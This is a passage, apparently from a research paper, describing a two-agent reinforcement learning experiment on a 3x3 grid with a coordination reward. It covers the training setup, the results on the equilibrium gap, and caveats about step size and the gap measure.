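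In the third experiment, two agents learn from sampled play on a 3 × 3 grid and earn a reward only when they are together in one of two opposite corners. They made 300 updates, each based on 10,000 steps of play, and chose random actions 10% of the time. The return rose, and the agents spent most of their time together in the rewarded corners. The gap came close to zero, but the random actions kept it from reaching zero.

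The method worked here with a step size of 10, at least 400 times the largest value the theorem allows. The experiment measures the gap by the largest averaged advantage, but the gain from a full deviation can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times larger.
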